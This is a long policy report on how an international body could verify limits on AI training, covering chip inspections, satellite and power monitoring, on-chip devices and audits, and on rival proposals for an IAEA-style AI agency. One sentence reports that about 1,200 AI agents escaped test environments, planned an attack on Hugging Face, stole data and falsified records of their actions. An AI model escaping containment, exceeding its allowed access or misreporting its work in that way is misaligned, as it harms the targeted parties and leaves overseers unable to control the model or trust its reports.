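Inspectors could visit data centres now. They would compare serial numbers with the operator's list, check that the machines worked and perhaps install cameras. As with cans of plutonium, they would need to check only a random sample. If 1 per cent of the 32,000 chips at a site were missing, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and suggest saving them for the riskiest cases. Inspectors learn about a site's layout, capacity and security, and may see equipment that belongs to the operator's other customers. Visits can also fail if inspectors are deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and deceiving inspectors about it.

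Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. One was a compulsory hardware list, which would be the basis for any inspection. Krawec rated it as hard to introduce. The technology is simple, but no international body has the power to demand the list.

### Power, satellites and public records

Satellites and electricity records can reveal undeclared sites. Large data centres need cooling equipment that stands out from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. In the example, the 32-megawatt site would be visible today, but three years later the same run would need only about 4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts,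 while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts.

Governments and private groups already use these methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Inspectors can use satellite images without the other country's permission, but they usually need permission to get power records, because the local electricity company holds them.

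Neither shows reliably what the chips are computing. Ansari reports that software in cooperative data centres has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has properly tested it against an operator who is trying to mislead it. Climate models and other large scientific calculations also use a lot of power for long periods, so relying on power data alone could cause false alarms, and no published study gives the rate.

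Public information could fill some gaps. Krawec gives her highest rating to an AI version of the IAEA's database of news, scientific papers and company announcements, because independent researchers could start one without anyone's consent. She gives voluntary company reports a middle rating because companies can stop making them.

### Devices on chips and networks

Chips could also keep records of their own work. Recent AI chips have security features that can prove which software is running, and cloud companies sell these to customers who want privacy. Nvidia's H100 also has counters that record operations, but Ansari notes that they are meant to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. In April 2026 he found no meter that would satisfy a suspicious government, and he judged the existing secure modes unsuited to the thousands of chips in a frontier run.

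Governments could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. A tap would record the data moving between chips, and inspectors would check whether it matched the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. These records would give inspectors evidence for other checks but wouldn't reveal undeclared sites.

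Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler device that limits how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code. Ansari is more doubtful about such limits because developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

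Taps and on-chip records could expose the most valuable secrets, because the data inside a cluster includes the model itself. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analyzing the data confidentially, on equipment that both sides have examined. They also list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with on-chip checks. China, for example, would have to trust that an American chip was reporting accurately and doing nothing else.

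### Re-running a sample

An agency could check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations and check whether the result matched the next saved copy.

With hourly copies, the 90-day run would have 2,160 intervals. If 5 per cent of the records were false, repeating 50 intervals would give a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. This would take about 2.3 per cent of the original computing, or roughly 750 chips for 90 days. The agency would therefore need a substantial data centre of its own.

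It would also need the weights, the code and the data, which are nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that all sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Ansari says the method still needs research.

Cryptography may eventually let AI developers satisfy inspectors without handing anything over. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a working prototype, released in November 2026, that proves a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. The proof takes about 17 seconds to check, but generating it takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would therefore add about 7 per cent to the total chip time. FlashProve covers running a model, not training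 it, and it can't show whether the model is safe.

Computing records are most useful if they account for all of a company's computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every chip-hour by purpose and let auditors check the log. They don't think a basic version would withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million H100 chips, 6 per cent of 90 days' computing is nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or almost two runs of the size in the example. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho poses the same problem, because it handles so much plutonium that even a small percentage error is a large amount.

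### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

Frontier training takes many people, and some of them would know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the tools that governments could use soonest, since neither needs new technology. Defectors helped reveal the Soviet biological programme and Iraq's nuclear one. If 100 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. Their decisions would probably not be independent, however, because a government that frightened one employee would usually frighten the rest.

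A whistleblower may be the only source of evidence about a site that satellites have not detected. But whistleblowers could also reveal trade and military secrets, so Baker and colleagues recommend private channels with a narrow scope. They are wary of better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. Intelligence agencies can also supply evidence, but other countries would find it hard to check.

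### The cost in secrets

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. Monitors would need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and used, and what network traffic they carry. Monitors could also use this information to work out how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

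Better analysis software would make this conflict worse, because software that can find an illegal run in the records can also reveal how fast a company runs experiments. A rival could also keep the records and analyze them later with stronger software. Governments would have to design the checks so that the inspected side could see exactly what left the building. Even then, they would have to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept, as they did in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

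### How long the tools would take

| Tool | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Ready now | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks by reply time | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-resistant operation counter inside chips | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread widely | Ansari |

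These are estimates of engineering time, and nearly all assume that governments or chip companies decide to pay for the work. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. He warns that chip production may spread to more companies and countries in about the time it takes to finish those tools.

Inspection also gets harder as compute needs fall. Four years of development and four of replacing old chips make eight years. If compute needs halved every year over that time, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 125. Needs may not fall that steadily, and by then frontier runs would probably be much larger and easier to detect. But to control models with today's frontier capabilities, an agency would have to find sites the size of a server room.

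An agreement made now would have to use simpler tools. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can verify that a known site is switched off even when they can't tell what its chips are computing. David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, reaches a similar conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey he posted on 1 December 2026. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and better verification would let them start again.

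## The argument over an atomic-energy-style agency for AI

Somebody would have to keep the chip registers, visit the data centres and decide how to respond to violations. Since 2023 the most common suggestion has been an IAEA for AI.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three co-founders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than human experts. They proposed an international authority that would inspect AI systems above some level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how developers released them. Each country would still decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed an agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked that the IAEA combined expertise with some regulatory power, but said only member states could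 create such an agency for AI.

Altman returned to the idea at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, calling for a body that could respond quickly to changing circumstances. OpenAI then moved toward US leadership. The company suggested a US-led body with China as a member, and on 2 July Altman called in the Financial Times for a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, pointed out that Altman's article left out the UN. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Altman did brief the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

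### One name for three jobs

People who ask for an IAEA for AI may want an agency that spreads safe uses of the technology and helps governments regulate it, one that checks whether developers or governments keep agreed rules, or one that decides how far development can go.

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material, but it doesn't set limits. Japan may hold tonnes of plutonium as long as it declares them. The cap on Iran's enrichment came from the 2015 deal, and the agency only checked compliance. Governments that wanted an agency to slow AI down would have to negotiate the limits themselves, probably in a separate treaty.

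Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would act mostly as a promoter. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about risks. The agency would have less power than the IAEA had in 1957, since it would not license every model and the proposal does not include inspections.

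Belfield describes an international inspection agency that would develop in stages. Each government would first make its own companies give notice of large training runs, protect their models from theft, report how their data centres are used and share safety tests. The agency would begin with joint tests of frontier models, move on to common safeguards, then monitor whether governments applied them, and finally carry out trial inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would do the job of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips.

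*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that, above a set amount of compute, developers face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, written for the legal website Just Security, also rely on audits and argue that rules can constrain both the development and the release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify. But the IAEA's experience with Iran suggests that acting on inspectors' findings is harder than producing them.

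### Do governments fear the same thing?

Most governments that joined the NPT feared the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have no similar agreement about AI. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes governments that accept that AI carries risks but disagree sharply about what those risks are, especially between rich and poor countries. The proposals also emphasize different risks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American law, lists cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI systems that act on their own. Chesterman and Hall put just as much weight on the gap between countries that shape AI and those that merely live with it.

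*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues expect no agreement on AI comparable to the NPT until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like. They argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping others from getting the bomb.

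But governments created the IAEA eleven years before the NPT opened for signature, when the two superpowers wanted different things from the agency, so it already existed when their interests converged. Accidents may also bring governments together. According to Trager (2026), about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments in the spring of 2026, planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest online store of AI models, stole private data and falsified the records of what they had done. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, adds that Beijing has its own reason for controls, since a system that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation would threaten the social order Beijing cares about.

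The disagreement is a serious problem for a limiter, which can't pause a project for being too dangerous unless its members agree on what that means. Nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but even they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The disagreement matters much less for a promoter, because its work would include finding out how dangerous the models are.

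### Private companies

Some critics think nuclear control is the wrong model for AI. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could detect, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world. Its preferred model is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak rules on money laundering.

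This is right about nuclear weapons but less so about the IAEA, which spends most of its effort on civilian plants, many of them privately owned. A private company owns Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, for example. Inspectors for the chemical weapons ban have also visited thousands of commercial factories. Belfield expects an AI agency to concentrate on the five to ten richest developers, which would be an easier caseload than the chemical industry.

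A better version of the objection, made by critics in Hatz's review, is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Nuclear inspectors can treat 5 per cent enriched uranium as fuel and 90 per cent as bomb material, but the same AI model may help both a hospital and a hacker. An inspector could confirm that a model was where the company had declared it and still learn little about the harm it could do.

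Chesterman and Hall see private ownership of AI as a reason to have an agency. They call AI governance mainly a public-private problem, since every government, whatever its politics, is struggling with technology that companies develop with little oversight. Governments do share that difficulty, but Washington and Beijing also regard their companies as national assets, so each may prefer light supervision of its own companies to close supervision of both countries' companies.

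### Inspecting the strongest states

The IAEA inspects very little in the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency couldn't work that way, because the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times. Exempting both would leave the agency overseeing about a tenth.

Great powers have accepted inspectors before. Russia and the United States let them watch the destruction of their chemical weapons, and the 1987 missile treaty allowed each to visit the other's bases. In both cases they were getting rid of weapons they could do without, but neither government considers frontier AI dispensable. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify in China, or whether Beijing would stop while American companies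 were ahead.

Better inspection could address the American worry but not the Chinese one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Terms that both countries would accept are hard to find. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States holds 75 and China 15. If both cut their compute by half, the United States still has five times as much as China. If both accept a ceiling of 15, the United States gives up 60 units and China gives up none.

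A limit on the size of each training run would be easier for both countries to accept, because they could train models of the same size and the United States would keep its extra chips for running them. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But Lee doesn't conclude that a deal is near, because each country still fears that if it slows down, the other will speed up.

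### Decades to build

Governments took three and a half years to turn Eisenhower's proposal into the IAEA, and another four decades to agree on the Additional Protocol, which widened its inspectors' access. AI will change much more in that time than nuclear reactors did. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would increase roughly 65-fold in three and a half years.

Belfield concedes that his institutions may take years or decades to build, but argues that they can start small and that each one creates pressure to close the loopholes around it. Chesterman and Hall suggest that a coalition of willing governments, scientific institutions and companies begin the work without waiting for every country. Its members might include Britain, France, Japan, India and the Gulf states, and the United States and China should not be able to delay the start. This would be quicker,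 but the agency's members would host few of the AI systems it was meant to monitor.

Others want to slow the technology down so that institutions can catch up. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of dangerous AI, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Korea Times article calls a slowdown the precondition for building systems to verify compliance, test dangerous abilities and track incidents. This is circular, because governments wouldn't trust a slowdown until they could check it.

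Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 working paper in which more than two dozen academics propose a way to address this circular problem with hardware. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make chips that can only run existing ones. Governments could then monitor a few chip factories instead of thousands of data centres. They would still have to deal with the millions of training chips already in use, and manufacturers would have to agree to the plan or be forced to follow it.

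### The IAEA's own failures

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and they caught North Korea cheating but couldn't stop it. The agency's defenders fairly reply that the Security Council was responsible for the failure in North Korea. They can also cite Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were about a sixth as likely as similar non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

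How reassuring that is depends on how many failures the world can survive. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If the main danger from AI is misuse by criminals, an agency that cut the number of dangerous projects by five-sixths would be well worth having. But if a single uncontrollable system could be catastrophic everywhere, the problem is more like eradicating polio, where the result depends on the least careful country.

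AI also leaves less time to react. North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after its false declaration to inspectors. A frontier training run may last 90 days, and the IAEA's board normally meets five times a year, so a similar board could easily learn of a forbidden run only after it had finished. Belfield and others therefore want to control access to chips beforehand. Suppliers can refuse a shipment without a Security Council vote. Refusal works best on countries that have to import chips, but the United States doesn't have to, and China is becoming less dependent on imports.

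Hatz also describes a strategy that needs no agency, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in a deliberate echo of nuclear deterrence. Each power would hold back from racing to superintelligence because it would know that its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Such a threat could also undermine an agency. After the bombing of Iran's declared plants, a government asked to register its data centres might reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

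### Who would run it

Any agency strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also stop a competitor. Lee suspects that some calls for restraint come from market leaders protecting their position, because rules adopted before latecomers catch up favour those already ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly worry that controls run by a club of advanced states may deepen the division between countries with the technology and those without, a complaint India made about the NPT.

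OpenAI's proposed US-led body is vulnerable on both counts. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) thinks AI rules will be legitimate only if middle powers and developing countries help write them, and warns against making AI governance an American instrument or an alliance aimed at China.

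The IAEA responded to this complaint by offering technical help, and most proposals for an AI agency copy that approach. The agency Belfield proposes would both monitor AI and share its benefits. "Chips for Peace", a plan by Cullen O'Keefe named after Eisenhower's speech, combines domestic regulation, wide sharing of benefits and restrictions on supplying states that don't join.

Sharing the technology is more awkward for AI than for nuclear power. A country with a power reactor still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make a bomb, but a country that receives a frontier model's weights has the complete model. The agency could let poorer countries use models over the internet while the developer kept the weights. That resembles the 1946 plan to lease reactor fuel, and it would leave those countries dependent on a supplier that could cut them off.

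### Inspecting governments instead of companies

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three ways to govern AI: preventing its spread, verifying an agreement among those who have it, and giving an international body a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, has since made a more modest proposal. In Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, Trager saw little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now and proposed a standards body that would write common rules and check whether governments apply them.

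Members would found it with a declaration at a summit, much as the G7 created the Task Force with a short paragraph. They would then agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop it. Trager expects governments could set up the body within months. The Task Force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

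Checking would be simple at first. The body's staff could read American laws and executive orders to learn whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. The body could also collect data from the cloud companies that supply computing power and, under agreements, directly from developers. It would certify countries that met the standards and flag those that didn't. Members could refuse to buy AI services from a flagged country or to sell to it. The Netherlands could hold back its chip-printing machines, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips.

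Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did, but this is the least certain part of the plan. The Task Force's lists work largely because banks fear American penalties. Under this plan, the United States would be one of the countries under pressure, and the Task Force has never listed it. The Netherlands and South Korea also depend on American technology and military protection, so it is hard to imagine them cutting off American chip companies over a safety rule.

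Reading laws reveals little about whether companies obey them, so an AI standards body would need practical tests like the Task Force's. It would also need staff who can judge whether a national regulator understands what a developer is doing, and governments already struggle to hire such people.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a national version in July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it as a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. It would be modeled on the regulator that oversees American stockbrokers, which is funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency. It could hire experts at industry salaries. Its independence would depend on how closely the government watched it, and other countries would have to decide whether to trust it.

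### A shared laboratory

A CERN for AI would have governments build frontier models together, which would let the partners see the work directly. The main obstacles are money and secrecy. Belfield calculates that if past growth continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. CERN costs its members less than $2 billion a year. CERN also publishes its results, but an AI laboratory that published a dangerous model would spread the danger.

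Belfield instead proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies, with tight security. It would begin with a pilot, grow in steps, absorb the remaining private projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The plan could reduce racing among Western companies, but Beijing would see it as a Manhattan Project, and secrecy might not delay rivals for long. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the original project despite its security, and he expects the main ideas behind advanced AI to leak about as fast.

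### A treaty to stop

The strictest proposals would halt work on superintelligence. One is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft contains specific numerical limits, described in the annotations as best guesses. The annotations also cite the NPT, which left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA. According to the annotations, governments might prefer smaller steps that keep the option of a halt open.

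MIRI researchers published a fuller version that November. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²² and require owners to register any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach the monitored level in 18 days but take about five years to reach the banned one. An owner of 16 or fewer unregistered chips could therefore run small experiments, but not train a model close to today's frontier.

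The logic is similar to that of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because inspectors who find a large undeclared training run under a general ban don't need to ask what it was for. But a halt requires the leading countries to give up more than any other proposal. The investor Albert Wenger argues on the blog Continuations that they would lose less than they think. He says businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI companies are spending heavily for shrinking returns and would all gain if they slowed together. If he is right, a pause would be easier to agree on, but each company would still do best if its rivals paused and it didn't.

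### Many bodies, or a market with conditions

By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had concluded that the search for a single institution was fading because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult. It expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies that each govern some uses or effects of AI. This suits a general-purpose technology, since regulators who already understand aircraft or drugs can oversee its use in those fields. But separate bodies may still leave something ungoverned, most likely the training of frontier models.

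Middle powers might fill part of this gap by using their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit AI products only if the developer accepts testing before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, and LaForge and Orr want a common plan ready for the Geneva summit in June 2027. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, this approach relies on the threat of lost trade. It would cover the models that companies sell abroad, but not those they keep for their own research or supply only to their own country's armed forces.

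| Proposal | What it borrows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | The IAEA's help to members; the climate panel's shared evidence | Inspection and penalties |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | IAEA inspection; the NPT's exchange of access for compliance | A hold over countries that make their own chips |
| Trager's standards body | The Task Force's lists; aviation's checks on regulators | International inspection of companies |
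| CERN for AI | Shared costs and shared staff | Control over projects that stay outside |
| MIRI's treaty | The Baruch Plan's ban on dangerous activity; IAEA inspection | A reward for stopping, apart from safety |
| Regime complex | The many bodies that deal with climate | Anyone responsible for the gaps |
| Middle-power market rules | The Montreal Protocol's trade limits | Models that companies never sell abroad |

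### The case for no global body

According to *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, a critical column in Perfil, the Trump administration reasons that regulation slows innovation and that the United States must not fall behind China. On this view, even an international agency that worked would be a mistake, because it would restrain the country that would otherwise win.

A more careful argument doesn't depend on winning. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI plan, opposes a single American licensing body. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one office to understand, and that requiring a licence to operate concentrates too much power in a body that lobbyists on either side can influence. An international licensing body would have both faults on a larger scale, and voters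 would find it harder to remove. Its mistakes would apply everywhere at once, while separate national rules at least let countries see which work better.

These are good reasons to keep an agency's powers narrow, particularly a limiter's. They are weaker reasons to restrict an inspector, and they barely apply to a promoter. Staying away also has disadvantages for Washington, even judged by its own goals. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the United States should help shape international AI rules because China is already winning support for its own approach in developing countries, which could raise costs for American companies there.

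Ball also wants some oversight of AI, and thinks private organisations can do much of the checking of developers' safety claims. American verifiers could do this for American models, but a government in Jakarta or Nairobi would have to trust their findings. Neither the verifiers nor that government would have any right to inspect a developer in China.

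## What governments have set up for AI

No international body has the right to inspect AI developers in any country. Governments have created several bodies for AI since 2023, but designed them for more limited work, such as summarising research, training officials and comparing test methods. They have also written one treaty, which concerns human rights more than dangerous models.

| | Members | Money and staff | Binds governments? | Access to AI companies |
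|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Support from UN staff | No | None by right |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Voluntary contributions | No | Companies may attend |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 states | New secretariat in Shanghai | Only on running the organisation | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten, including the EU | Each government pays for its own institute | No | Through voluntary agreements with some members |
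| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Council of Europe staff | Yes | Through each state's own law |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly conference on AI in a single resolution on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel a significant overreach. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April and launched a preliminary report on 1 July.

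The panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to tell governments what policy to adopt. Because governments don't approve its text line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, it could report within five months of its appointment. But governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. In September it also released a brief on the risk of losing human control over AI. The panel has no right to see information that companies keep private. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI companies to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but they are free to decline.

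The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together governments, companies, academics and campaign groups in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a two-day annual forum for exchanging views, without negotiations. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing organisations. The second meeting is due in May 2027.

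The Dialogue is useful mainly because every country can attend. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries outside all earlier international initiatives on AI governance, and note that more than 150 have no large AI data centre. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first meeting, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that developing countries worry they may never catch up. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a single agreement with six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models. Governments would presumably have to give it a new mandate first.

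### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

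WAICO is a formal international organisation outside the UN system, and any state may join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* summarises the agreement, under which a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's three priorities are helping countries build AI skills, matching those that need AI products with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these involves inspecting developers or limiting what they build, so WAICO would mostly do the AI equivalent of the IAEA's promotional work.

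Most of the resources so far come from China. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. If WAICO's other 36 members took all the places, each would get an average of about 28 a year. That is a modest benefit, but signing seems to have required very little of them.

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's territory and population, though their share of the population is closer to two-fifths. China is the only member with leading frontier developers, so a WAICO rule on frontier models would apply mainly to Chinese companies. SESEC also questions whether members will shape the organisation's standards or end up adopting China's. A member is quite likely to adopt China's standards where a ministry trains its staff in China and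 runs its services on Chinese models, because the ministry will find Chinese rules the easiest to copy.

### The safety institutes

Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and other governments followed. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

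The British and American institutes come closer to inspecting frontier developers than anyone else does. They test models before release under voluntary agreements with the main companies, as Accascina, a former UN development official, describes. The British institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. But a company can choose which model to hand over and when, and it breaks no international rule if it stops cooperating. By contrast, when North Korea turned away IAEA inspectors in 1993, the refusal became a case for the agency's Board.

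The network doesn't share this access among its members. Its joint exercises have dealt mostly with method, such as whether institutes get the same result when they run the same test on the same model. This work is necessary because a government won't accept a foreign test result it can't reproduce. But joining gave Kenya no new right to see American models. Accascina asks why two countries should have a safety assurance that the other 191 UN members lack, and proposes starting with a small UN testing unit.

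In June 2026 the American government went much further than testing and used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. About two weeks later it allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use the model again. European officials complained that they now depended on decisions made in Washington. No international body took part in either decision.

### The Council of Europe convention

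The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed the following February. A year after the treaty opened, no signatory had ratified it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

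States that ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention must make sure that AI used by public bodies respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules directly or take other measures it considers appropriate. The convention excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. It mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use, so a private company training a frontier model falls largely outside it. Parties must report to a conference of members within two years of joining, but the conference can't punish them.

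The treaty could still help someone wrongly denied a benefit by government software, a problem that far more people are likely to face soon than a runaway AI model.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for something closer to an agency (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That day it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and Turkey. News reports give different totals, partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

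The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

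Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the institution would do less. It would help governments with verification and then call a meeting, and nothing in the text would let it stop a project. The first request is also odd, because only governments can make companies' testing mandatory, and the leaders who signed could start with the companies in their own countries.

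Hindustan Times points out that the appeal creates no agency and defines no thresholds. The thresholds may be the hardest part. A threshold based on what a model can do, unlike one based on compute, requires someone to test the model. The institution would therefore need the access to models that the British and American institutes now have by invitation.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). These six countries host nearly all the leading AI developers. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed and are also founding members of WAICO, so joining the Chinese organisation hasn't kept governments from asking for verification elsewhere.

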